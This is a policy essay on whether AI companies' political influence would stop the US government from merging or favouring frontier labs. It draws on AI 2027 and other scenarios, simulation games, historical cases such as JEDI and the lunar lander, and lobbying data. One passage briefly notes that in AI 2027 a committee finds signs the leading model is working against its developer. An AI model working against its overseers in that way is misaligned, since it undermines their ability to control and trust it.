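Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea of a government-led project in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He expected the national security establishment to take charge of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028, as the labs approached superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything. He imagined the government forming a joint venture with the labs and the main cloud providers, perhaps through defence contracts, rather than seizing the labs. Congress would be involved because of the sums required. He expected the labs to join more or less voluntarily, much as several of them had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023.

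In Aschenbrenner's account, few rivals are left outside the joint project to object. But Google and Meta would first have to decide that they preferred a share in it to their own labs, and he largely relies on the seriousness of the situation to persuade them. The 2023 commitments are a weak precedent, because they required little of the labs and applied to all who signed.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a person. The proposal was less centralised than that name suggests. It called for multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act for the things they needed. Congress could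 follow this advice in full without favouring one lab. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has also spoken about merging labs, which would leave much less room for rival firms.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, cites both Aschenbrenner and the commission and examines the security problems of such a project. It warns that US data centres depend on components made in China, many of which could be compromised, and that adversaries could also cut off supplies. These problems give officials a reason to concentrate the work even if they have no favourite. If the government can properly secure only one or two sites, whichever lab occupies them gains an advantage. Its rivals would find it harder to argue against a security measure than against a gift to a competitor.

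### A forced transfer of compute

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a merger in far more detail. It follows AI progress from 2025, month by month for much of the story. It calls the leading US lab OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. China's leading lab is DeepCent. In late 2027 the story splits into two endings, depending on whether a committee overseeing OpenBrain votes to slow down after finding signs that its best model is working against the company.

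The government and the companies clash or bargain at four points:

| Date in the story | What the government does | What people in the industry do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | The president considers nationalising OpenBrain, then only adds security requirements to its contract | Technology leaders who advise him argue against nationalisation |
| July 2027 | The president declines to slow OpenBrain down | Trailing labs push for immediate regulation and fail |
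| October 2027 | The White House gets joint oversight of OpenBrain and considers replacing its chief executive | OpenBrain's employees protest and he keeps his job |
| November 2027 (slowdown ending) | The president uses the DPA to shut down five trailing labs' projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain | The trailing labs' leaders agree in return for concessions |

The industry's influence works in February, when the president's advisers tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs" and he holds off. This protects the leading lab from the state, but it does nothing to protect the other labs from the leading lab.

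In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the trailing labs are trying to have OpenBrain slowed down by July, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has the president's support. It has been working for the Defense Department since late 2026. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that this work might run through an "other transaction" agreement with the highest priority rating, though they are not at all confident that it would. The contract is public, but OpenBrain does not emphasise it. OpenBrain also wants good relations with the White House because officials can cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps hold back its competitors. Congress and the courts are too slow, divided or deferential to intervene.

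This is close to what Baumgartner and colleagues found in their study of lobbying, where the president's position mattered more than money. It isn't independent support for that finding, because the scenario's writers chose the outcome. They also had the rivals start lobbying late. Real labs watch each other's government contracts closely and would probably begin lobbying well before falling so far behind.

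AI 2027 describes a White House contingency plan, drawn up in August 2027, to transfer compute from other US companies to OpenBrain if China threatens the US lead. OpenBrain then has 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, China's DeepCent has 10 per cent, and all US companies together have 70 per cent. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share to 50 per cent, so its US rivals would lose 30 of their 50 percentage points, or three-fifths of their compute.

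Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, and suggest that the government might end their opposition by bringing them in. They agree with the deterrence claim that united resistance would be a serious obstacle, but disagree about whether the executives would stay united.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has shelved its most capable model and is losing its lead, so the president negotiates with the other labs. Their leaders want to keep their power and distrust OpenBrain's safety record. They accept what AI 2027 calls a form of soft nationalisation because they get places in the project. The committee that oversees OpenBrain grows to include five to ten technology executives and as many officials, including the president, and the whole committee must approve changes to the rules that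 govern the AI's behaviour.

### Would the rivals take the deal?

The bargain is plausible in outline. In the previous section's invented example, cash was a poor way to buy off a rival because somebody had to pay it. A share of control over the world's most powerful AI might be worth far more to a rival than any sum the government could offer. Sharing control also addresses one of the rivals' strongest public arguments, that nobody should trust OpenBrain alone with such a system.

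The offer goes mainly to the chief executives, however, and they don't own all of the compute. A committee seat does little for shareholders in Google or Meta, whose company would be selling most of its AI chips to a competitor. They might sue, or demand a price that OpenBrain could not pay. Founders with voting control could accept more easily than hired chief executives.

Each lab also has a reason to hold out. If four of the five have agreed, the last can ask for better terms, and the others know this when they negotiate. A president could respond by going ahead without the last lab or by threatening its existing contracts. The story omits this bargaining, where the rivals' political influence would matter most.

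The law makes the rivals' consent more important, because a president cannot use the Defense Production Act to requisition data centres, and their owners could fight his other orders in court. He would hardly need to compel the owners if they agreed.

Rapid AI progress helps the president because courts are slow by comparison. Even the steel seizure case took about two months, and by this point in *AI 2027* OpenBrain's models are compressing years of research into weeks. A rival could therefore win its case after OpenBrain had already benefited from the transferred chips. This argument depends on the scenario's forecast of AI progress. If progress were slower, lawsuits and elections would have time to affect the outcome.

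The transfer also looks too quick. The United States moves most of five companies' compute to OpenBrain in about a month. In the same story, China begins to centralise its AI research in mid-2026, and at first its companies mostly share ideas while they finish existing work. DeepCent's collective starts with about half of the country's AI compute and takes roughly a year to gather almost all of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that much of the other half was running services such as recommendation algorithms, and that different types of chip are hard to connect efficiently. OpenBrain would face similar problems, because Google designs its own chips and Meta uses many of its own for advertising and recommendations. Cloud customers would also lose capacity, which would give many other businesses a reason to oppose the transfer.

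The background to the merger also limits its value as a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the ending in which the labs keep racing, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point, and they do not recommend it as a plan. In that ending, the president needs the rivals' compute because OpenBrain has lost its lead by slowing down. If OpenBrain kept using its best model, as it does in the race ending, this reason for the transfer would be much weaker.

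### When no lab is far ahead

In *AI 2027*, the president can easily choose OpenBrain because it is well ahead. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit that published the scenario, later relaxed that assumption. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. The change reflects the industry at the start of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead.

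A narrow lead makes favouritism harder to justify, because the government gains little by choosing OpenBrain's models over NeuroMorph's. It also makes rival labs harder to persuade to give up their compute. A lab that is nine months behind might do so in return for a seat on a committee, but a lab that is one month behind would be giving up a real chance of winning.

Close competition might still lead to a merger. Three similar labs could each offer to lead a national project, and each might prefer this to an expensive race because it expected the government to choose it. Officials who feared China could also conclude that the three labs were duplicating one another's experiments. Either could happen even if the losing labs were politically powerful, as long as each misjudged its chances until it was too late to organise.

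### Control without takeover

Soft nationalisation (partial control) avoids most of these problems. People who expect it think total nationalisation is unlikely, partly because taking the labs out of companies such as Google and Meta would wreck those companies' long-term plans and provoke massive legal and political resistance. The government can get most of what it wants in other ways. It could require approval for large training runs, vet customers, put representatives on boards, or station permanent staff inside the labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants.

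The scenarios come closest to the deterrence claim here, because the firms' likely resistance directly shapes what officials choose. But officials have other reasons for the same choice. Many US officials believe that private competition produces faster innovation, and they have no reason to attempt a takeover if lesser controls meet their security needs. The prediction would be the same whether the firms' resistance mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

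Partial control does not guarantee equal treatment either, because the same tools can cover every lab or just one. Resident inspectors at all the labs would leave competition largely intact, while a joint research programme with a single lab could give it data and access that the others lack. A rival that would fight the loss of its data centres might not notice a series of such programmes, or might not bother to oppose them.

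### A plan that needs more labs

The AI Futures Project itself recommends having multiple AI developers rather than a single national champion. Its *AI 2040* (2026) describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that under the plan, multiple companies in multiple countries would develop AI slowly and safely. New chips would go to data centres with foreign inspectors, and research on training new models would be public, which would help trailing companies catch up.

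The leading labs would probably oppose this plan because they would have to publish the methods that keep them ahead, while trailing firms would gain. A coalition of Google, Meta and xAI might therefore support or oppose the plan depending on who was leading when the government proposed it, and a firm could change sides within a year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote both scenarios, acknowledged when discussing the plan on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that the scenario simply assumes the government does what he and his co-authors recommend. He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in it before the deal with China, since he thinks serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first. US labs would lobby hardest over the terms at that earlier stage.

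Kokotajlo also gave a reason to doubt the deterrence claim. He called several frontier companies in one country "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could decide to nationalise them. He therefore wants frontier labs in several countries, rather than relying on US companies to restrain a president. Public research would be a more modest safeguard, because outsiders could compare the labs' conduct if a regulator punished one it disliked and ignored similar conduct by another.

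He was encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 lab employees who wanted the government to be able to slow AI development, and said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. The petition is weak evidence about how labs would respond to favouritism, because a lab can support a slowdown that applies to every lab and still fight one that leaves a competitor ahead.

### What players can and cannot show

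Simulation exercises replace a single author's choices with decisions by several people. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams lead countries and large technology companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. One recurring theme was the difficulty of reconciling corporate and national interests. The facilitators also saw players reach international agreements that proved fragile, and unexpected crises change the course of AI development in the games.

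Facilitators' experience helps identify patterns like these, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a government would merge labs. Players know they are in a game and that shareholders will not sue them over their decisions. Facilitators also decide what happens when a government team tries something drastic. If they let a president move chips by decree, the companies lose before anyone has tested their political influence.

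The AI Futures Project has its own tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials, companies and others and respond to events. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of them, along with feedback from more than 100 people, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. The scenario and the exercises are therefore not independent evidence. If players repeatedly merged labs, that may be partly why the scenario includes a merger.

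The outcome also depends on who plays the companies. When one player controls all the trailing labs, the exercise removes the free-rider problem that Olson described, since that player cannot wait for another rival to act. This makes the opposition look stronger than it would be. Leaving the trailing labs without a player makes it look weaker, because their compute becomes something for the president to hand out. Few players are likely to represent all the mixed interests that Amazon or Google has as an investor, cloud provider and developer.

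Kokotajlo defends such work as a way to test plans rather than predict policy. He told Lawfare that many plans turn out to be impractical once people work through how to carry them out, a method he calls scenario scrutiny. Applying this method to *AI 2027* shows that the president would have to win over five chief executives, find legal authority for the transfer, pay the owners and keep other customers' services running. A president who had not prepared for these steps might give up even if no company lobbied him.

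A more direct test of the deterrence claim would assign a player to each large firm, give the firms realistic investments and contracts, and run the same crisis many times. The firms could lobby, sue and bargain in half the games but not in the other half. If the players acting as president merged labs about equally often either way, the firms' opposition would have made little difference to them. If they merged labs much less often when the firms could oppose it, that would show that players take such opposition seriously, though real presidents, who have to win elections and keep donors, might still behave differently.

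## Earlier cases in which Washington chose one supplier

In seven American cases, administrations had to deal with owners, courts and Congress, whereas presidents in simulation exercises can move one company's assets to another by decree. In three of the cases, a firm that Washington had left out fought the decision. These concerned the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, NASA's lunar lander and the second engine for the F-35 fighter. In three more, Washington brought rivals together by pooling aircraft patents in 1917, creating the satellite company Comsat in 1962 and funding the chip consortium Sematech in 1987. In the seventh, the federal government took over the whole railway industry during the First World War and favoured no company within it.

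For each case, the table shows what the government wanted, what the firms did, which body they turned to and how it ended. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes and rules on bid protests.

| Case | What the government wanted | What the firms did | Which body they used | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEDI, 2018–2021 | One cloud supplier for the Pentagon | Rivals objected before the award, and Amazon sued after it | GAO, courts, the president | The Pentagon cancelled it and later shared the work among four firms |
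| Lunar lander, 2021–2023 | Two landers, but it had money for one | Blue Origin protested, sued and lobbied | GAO, a court, Congress | SpaceX kept its contract and Blue Origin won another |
| F-35 engine, 2006–2011 | One engine maker | General Electric and Rolls-Royce lobbied to stay in | Congress | Congress paid for a second engine, then stopped |
| Aircraft patents, 1917 | Cheap aircraft without patent disputes | Large patent holders bargained, and outsiders protested | A federal committee, the president | The pool lasted until 1975 |
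| Comsat, 1962 | One satellite company | Telephone and telegraph companies took shares | Congress | Those companies bought half the stock |
| Sematech, 1987 | A stronger chip industry | Fourteen firms joined, and some outsiders complained | Congress | Federal money ended in 1996 |
| Railways, 1917–1920 | One wartime transport system | Owners accepted a guaranteed rent | Congress | The owners got their railways back |

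These cases are well documented, and each resembles one way the government might favour an AI developer. They are not a random sample. People remember contract disputes in which somebody overturned or delayed an award, so the first three cases probably make resistance look more effective than it usually is.

Two single-supplier awards survived protests from large competitors. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon alone a cloud contract worth up to $600 million. IBM protested and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) partly agreed, but the Court of Federal Claims restored Amazon's award, and the CIA did not bring in several cloud suppliers until 2020. In 2015 the Air Force chose Northrop Grumman alone to build its new bomber. Boeing and Lockheed Martin, two of the country's largest defence contractors, protested together, but GAO rejected their protest in February 2016 and they gave up.

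### The JEDI cloud contract

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, was a plan for one cloud company to handle much of the Pentagon's computing for up to ten years, at a cost of up to $10 billion. Pentagon officials argued that using several suppliers would make the system slower to build and harder to run.

Rivals objected to the plan before the Pentagon awarded the contract, which most of the industry expected Amazon to win. Oracle and IBM complained to GAO that the Pentagon should use more than one supplier, and Oracle then sued, but neither company got the terms changed. Google dropped out in October 2018, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles on the use of AI. The complaints delayed the Pentagon, which had meant to choose a supplier in 2018 but slipped to 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Department of Defense Cancels the Controversial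 $10B JEDI Cloud Contract*.

The rivals' complaints about the contract also reached President Trump, who told reporters in July 2019 that he was hearing them from companies including Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. His defence secretary then reviewed the plan, and in October the Pentagon gave the whole contract to Microsoft.

Amazon sued the following month. It claimed that Trump had pressed the Pentagon to choose Microsoft because he disliked Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos, but the Pentagon vehemently denied this (The Washington Times, 2021). In February 2020 a judge stopped work on the contract on narrower grounds, finding that Amazon was likely to show that the Pentagon had misjudged the data storage Microsoft offered in one of the pricing exercises. The Pentagon re-examined the bids and chose Microsoft again that September.

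That left the claim of presidential bias. In January 2021 the Pentagon warned Congress that if the court agreed to hear this claim, the case might last long enough to put the contract's future in doubt. In April the court refused to dismiss Amazon's case. The law firm PilieroMazza points out that the Pentagon cancelled JEDI only two months later, on 6 July.

The Pentagon instead attributed the cancellation to changes in its requirements and advances in the cloud industry, in a statement quoted in AWSInsider's *Microsoft-AWS Fight Over JEDI Now Moot as DoD Kills Project* (2021). This may well be true, but JEDI was out of date largely because the disputes had delayed it for so long. The January warning suggests that officials were also thinking about the lawsuit.

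On the day the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported that it planned to divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon. In December 2022 the Pentagon instead chose four companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, to compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total. Google had not bid for JEDI, and Oracle had lost every legal challenge to it.

JEDI is the best precedent for the deterrence claim, since the Pentagon tried to rely on one large technology firm and had to give up. But Amazon's lawyers did more to force that outcome than its lobbyists. Political access seems to have mattered most in 2019, when the president took up the complaints of Amazon's rivals, but the contract that followed still went to one company. If Amazon's account of that award is right, it lost because the president disliked its founder, despite being one of the richest companies in the world.

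### The lunar lander

In April 2020 NASA gave Blue Origin, Dynetics and SpaceX contracts worth $967 million in all to design landers that would take astronauts to the Moon. Six months later it invited the three to bid for the next stage and said it preferred to choose two companies, if it had the money.

It didn't have the money. Congress provided $850 million for landers in fiscal 2021, about a quarter of NASA's request. After other commitments, about $345 million remained for the new contracts that year, according to GAO's *Blue Origin Federation, LLC; Dynetics, Inc.-A Leidos Company* (2021). The bids were far apart:

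| Bidder | Price | Technical rating | Management rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $2.94 billion | Acceptable | Outstanding |
| Blue Origin | $6.00 billion | Acceptable | Very good |
| Dynetics | $9.08 billion | Marginal | Very good |

Even SpaceX had asked for more in the first year than NASA could pay. NASA invited only SpaceX to revise its payment schedule, and in April 2021 awarded it the sole contract.

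Most observers had expected two awards. Blue Origin, which Bezos also founded, complained that NASA had "moved the goalposts at the last minute", as The Space Review reported. The company argued that NASA should have told all three bidders about the shortage of money and let them revise their offers. Dynetics also protested.

GAO rejected both protests on 30 July 2021. NASA had repeatedly warned bidders that the number of awards depended on funding and that it might make one or none. GAO also considered a complaint that NASA had excused SpaceX from a requirement about safety reviews before each launch. It held that this was not enough to uphold the protests, because the losing bidders could not show a reasonable possibility that the waiver had harmed their chances. Blue Origin sued in the Court of Federal Claims that August and lost in November.

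Blue Origin also sought a contract through politics. Bezos publicly offered to waive up to $2 billion in payments if NASA gave the company a contract. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, Blue Origin's home state, added a requirement for a second lander to a large technology bill. The bill, which also authorised about $10 billion for the programme, passed the Senate in June 2021 but never became law in that form.

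In March 2022 NASA announced a competition for a second lander and excluded SpaceX from it. Blue Origin beat a team led by Dynetics and won a contract worth $3.4 billion in May 2023, two years after losing the first competition. The company promised to spend at least as much of its own money. SpaceX kept its original contract and received a further $1.15 billion in 2022.

Lobbying may have helped Blue Origin win the second lander contract, since senators kept pressing NASA to hire a second company. But NASA had wanted two companies from the start, Congress had by then raised the lander budget to well over $1 billion a year, and Blue Origin asked for much less public money the second time. Any of these could explain the contract even if NASA did not fear Blue Origin's influence. Blue Origin did not prevent the first award from going to SpaceX, which has since merged with xAI.

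### The second F-35 engine

Congress wanted two engine suppliers for the F-35, and the Pentagon wanted one. In fiscal 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to make sure that engine makers would compete for its new fighter. Both finalists in the fighter competition used a Pratt & Whitney engine, so that company became the main supplier without winning a separate engine contest. General Electric and Rolls-Royce developed an alternative engine that would fit the same aircraft.

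The Pentagon supported a second engine for the F-35 until fiscal 2006 and then tried to cancel it. Congress put the money back every year from fiscal 2007 to fiscal 2010. By the end of fiscal 2009 it had provided about $2.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*. Congress had also passed a law requiring the Pentagon to keep developing two engines.

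Supporters of a second engine argued that one faulty design could ground nearly all of the country's strike fighters at once, and that a competitor might make Pratt & Whitney cheaper and more responsive. When the Air Force bought engines for the F-15 and F-16 from two makers between 1985 and 1990, they split the business 51 per cent to 49. But a second engine would need its own factory tools, spare parts and mechanics, and finishing it would cost another $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion. The Pentagon and a research institute that advises it calculated that competition would not save enough to repay this, while GAO calculated that it would.

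Congress was divided. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Representative John Murtha, who ran the House subcommittee on defence spending, said lawmakers expected the Air Force to build the engine eventually. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* says that the Senate voted in July 2009 to remove the money unless the Pentagon certified that the engine was worth the cost. The final bills still funded the engine, and President Obama signed them despite having threatened a veto over it.

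In February 2011, the House voted 233 to 198 to cut the engine's funding. Republicans had just won the House on a promise to reduce spending. The new Speaker, John Boehner, supported the project and came from the part of Ohio where General Electric makes engines, but many of his party's new members voted against it. The Pentagon ended the programme on 25 April. General Electric and Rolls-Royce continued with their own money until 2 December, when they gave up.

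For four years, two large companies and their allies in Congress overrode the president's choice of a single supplier. They could do this because the engine needed public money, which only Congress can provide. But they had to win that money again every year, and a single defeat was enough for the Pentagon to prevail. Pratt & Whitney lobbied hard for the Pentagon's position, so the case does not show that corporate influence as a whole favours competition.

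### Three ways of combining rivals

The aircraft patent pool began with a dispute over royalties. The Wright brothers had patented a method of keeping an aeroplane balanced in flight, and the courts had mostly upheld a broad reading of the patent. In December 1916 its new owner, Wright-Martin, demanded 5 per cent of the price of every aircraft other companies sold, with a minimum of $10,000 a year from each. Glenn Curtiss, the Wrights' main rival, demanded royalties on his own patents. The armed forces feared the dispute would stifle production just as the country was about to enter the war.

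The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor, was asked for help. It first considered changing the law to force patent owners to license their inventions. It then asked Congress for $1 million to acquire patents by purchase or condemnation and, backed by that threat, proposed that the companies share them, according to the committee's official history from NASA (2024). Manufacturers would pay a common association $200 per aircraft, of which Wright-Martin would get $135, Curtiss $40 and the association $25.

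After the United States entered the war in April 1917, it multiplied its aircraft orders, which would have paid the two patent owners far more than anyone had planned. The committee therefore insisted on a limit, which the Court of Claims' decision in *Manufacturers Aircraft Ass'n v. United States* (1933) puts at $2 million for each company. In 1918 the government had the royalty halved for the rest of the war and limited the two companies to a combined $2 million from wartime aircraft.

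Neither company became the government's sole supplier. Members of the patent pool still competed to build aircraft, and the government could also buy from firms outside the pool. It had bought 2,194 aircraft from them by the end of 1928. According to the Court of Claims, Curtiss paid $969,900 in royalties as a manufacturer during the war and received $418,920 back as a patent owner.

The pool's opponents had less influence. In August 1917 the Aeronautical Society of America telegraphed President Wilson that the government had created an aircraft trust that served large manufacturers at the expense of everyone else. The committee asked the Justice Department for an opinion, and the department declared the pool legal. According to NASA's history, even the pool's keenest defenders could not deny that it favoured large companies over small inventors.

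Historians disagree about whether the government needed to step in. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that patents had not held up production and that officials exaggerated the problem to get cheap technology. The government bought most American aircraft, so it could largely dictate the price. An article about their research, Oxford University Press' *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), notes that the Wright company never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after beating him in court. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) disputes their evidence. On either account, the owners of the industry's most valuable patents gave way to their main customer, the government.

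The pool lasted for more than half a century after the emergency ended. In March 1972 the government sued the association and 20 companies, including Boeing and Lockheed (Department of Justice, 1972). It alleged that a 1928 version of the agreement had weakened competition in research, because a member that obtained rights to a patent had to let the others obtain them on the same terms. The companies agreed to dissolve the pool, and the court entered its final judgment in November 1975.

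The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) gave established firms a share in a new monopoly. By 1962 AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system, had built an experimental satellite called Telstar and wanted to expand its work on satellites. The Kennedy administration wanted a working satellite network before the Soviet Union, but did not want AT&T to control it. Some aerospace companies also wanted a share in the network.

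The Communications Satellite Act, which Kennedy signed on 31 August 1962, created one private company, Comsat, to run the American part of an international satellite network. The law reserved half of Comsat's stock for communications carriers such as AT&T and offered the other half to the public. The carriers and the public shareholders each chose six directors, and the president appointed three. When Comsat sold $200 million of stock in 1964, AT&T bought about 29 per cent of the company.

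The main opponents were a group of senators who thought the government should own a system that public research had made possible. They filibustered the bill for days until the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end debate, the first time it had ended a filibuster since 1927. AT&T's political influence helps explain why the law was so favorable to the carriers, but AT&T did not win control of the satellite business. It accepted a large minority stake in a single national supplier, much as the leaders of the trailing labs in *AI 2027* accept seats on a committee.

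Sematech was a looser arrangement, a joint research centre whose members kept their own factories and went on competing to sell chips. American chipmakers were losing ground to Japan in the mid-1980s, and the Pentagon worried about depending on foreign chips. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, set up the centre in 1987 and concentrated its research on manufacturing methods and equipment. Congress gave it about $100 million a year, which the members matched.

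Some smaller companies complained that their taxes were helping larger competitors, and T. J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress Semiconductor, made that case to Congress. Sematech charged each member at least $1 million a year, a lot for a small firm. Three of the fourteen members left in the early 1990s, and the consortium gave up federal money after 1996.

This kind of cooperation still has supporters. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) propose the joint chip research of that period as a model for research on how AI systems work. They say the chip research cost Congress nearly $1 billion. They also suggest that the government use the Defense Production Act's voluntary agreements to let labs decide together when to hold back dangerous models. Even an arrangement open to every lab could put smaller ones at a disadvantage if the largest labs wrote the rules.

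Firms kept their main businesses in all three of these schemes. Aircraft makers shared patents but kept their factories, AT&T gave up satellites but kept its telephone network, and chipmakers pooled only part of their research. Merging compute would require Google or Meta to give up much more.

### The railways

The railways are a closer precedent for a transfer on this scale. After the United States entered the First World War, the companies tried to coordinate their traffic voluntarily. By the end of 1917, loaded wagons were backed up for miles outside the eastern ports. Government agencies had worsened the congestion by issuing so many priority orders that, on some lines, most of the freight had priority. Priority-rated orders for computing power could fail in the same way if several agencies issued them freely.

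President Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December 1917. A 1916 law authorised him to take over transport in wartime, an authority President Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran the railways as one system. He sent freight by the most direct route, whichever company owned the track, and sent locomotives and wagons where they were needed.

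The railroad owners had little reason to fight the takeover. They kept their shares, and in March 1918 Congress promised each company a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The rent totaled roughly $900 million a year, more than the whole federal government had spent in fiscal 1916. A very high price therefore does not always prevent a wartime takeover, particularly if the government can rent the assets instead of buying them.

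No railway gained a lasting advantage, but competition among them largely stopped while the government was in charge. After the war McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of federal control, and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. The owners wanted their property back. Congress sided with them, and federal control ended on 1 March 1920.

### What decided the outcomes

Political weight cannot explain why Amazon succeeded in court and Blue Origin failed, because the two companies had similar amounts of it. Both had Bezos behind them, both could afford the best lawyers, and both took their complaints to the Court of Federal Claims within two years of each other. Amazon got an order that stopped JEDI because it had found a probable mistake in how the Pentagon judged the bids. Blue Origin lost because NASA had told it in writing that the agency might choose only one company.

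Officials' own doubts about depending on one supplier explain much of the rest. NASA wanted a second lander in case the first was late or failed, and Congress asked for a second F-35 engine before Pratt & Whitney had won anything. A president might want several AI developers for the same reason, even without pressure from Google or Meta. If one lab's models turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the armed forces would need another supplier.

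The disputes also fit Olson's account of small groups, in which the member with the most at stake carries most of the burden. Amazon paid for the lawsuit that ended JEDI, and Google and Oracle then shared in the successor contract. Dynetics protested alongside Blue Origin but did not join its lawsuit. In both cases one firm had lost enough to sue alone, so free-riding did not prevent a challenge. If the government favoured a single AI developer, one determined rival might also be enough to start a lawsuit, though it would need legal grounds to win.

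When the government combined rivals, it gave the strongest firms a reason to agree. The patent owners got royalties, AT&T got shares, the chipmakers got public money, and the railways got rent. The Aeronautical Society and Cypress could only complain. In all four cases, political influence affected the terms firms received more than whether the government went ahead.

These cases leave out plans that officials dropped early because they expected a fight, and the deterrence claim is mostly about such plans. The 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied have the same gap.

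### How AI differs

AI moves faster than any of these industries did. The Pentagon took more than three years to replace the JEDI award with contracts for four firms, and Blue Origin waited two years for its second chance. Leading labs replace their best models within months, so a court victory after two years could come too late, as it might for the trailing labs in *AI 2027*. A GAO protest triggers an automatic freeze, but an agency can override it if it finds the need urgent and compelling. Officials who believed they were in a race with China would probably try to do so.

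The government paid for most of the work on the F-35 engines, so General Electric and Rolls-Royce gave up within eight months of losing that funding. AI labs depend on private customers and investors, so a lab could carry on after losing a federal contract. It could not carry on in the same way without its data centres, and would probably fight much harder to keep them than any company fought over JEDI.

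As a customer, the government also has less power over AI companies. In 1917 it could press the patent owners to accept low royalties because it bought most American aircraft. JEDI would have paid at most about $1 billion a year on average, a small sum for Google or Microsoft. To bring these firms into a merger, the government would have to rely more on legal compulsion or offer them something their private customers cannot.

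More money is also at stake now. AT&T's holding in Comsat cost it less than $60 million, and the patent owners settled for a few million dollars each. Leading AI developers are worth more than a trillion dollars, largely because investors expect them to dominate a technology that is still developing. A share in a national project would have to be very valuable to compensate them for giving up that prospect, so the kind of bargain that worked in 1917 and 1962 would be harder to strike.

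## How much the firms spend and whom they can reach

Firms with this much to lose have good reason to spend money on politics. Their lobbying reports and most of their election donations are public, but these records don't show how often a founder phones the president.

### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government report their spending every quarter. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars, with dashes for missing figures.

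| Firm | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | – | – | – |
| Google (Alphabet) | 16.62 | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | – |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| X (part of xAI) | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.19 | – |

Most of the 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Amazon's 2025 figure comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which repeats Bloomberg's numbers, and Anthropic's comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from a list by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of the industry,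 and most of those for the second quarter come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). For the third quarter, Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other three come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

The last row covers only a small part of Elon Musk's lobbying. Tesla spent another $1.57 million in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks ties between business and government. SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, also has what Legis1 calls a substantial federal lobbying operation, and it used to pay one outside firm $80,000 a quarter.

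Analysts don't agree on the totals. Axios puts Google's spending in the second quarter of 2026 at $3.57 million, well below Issue One's figure for its parent company, and Infobae puts Nvidia's 2025 total at $6 million. They may count subsidiaries and outside lobbying firms differently. Companies can also choose how to define lobbying. Nvidia uses a definition from tax law, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the public but fewer contacts with executive officials. OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the federal lobbying law, so Nvidia's narrow lead over Anthropic in the third quarter means very little.

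The larger differences in spending are shrinking. Meta spent more than eight times as much as Anthropic in 2025, but less than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026. In mid-2022, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists.

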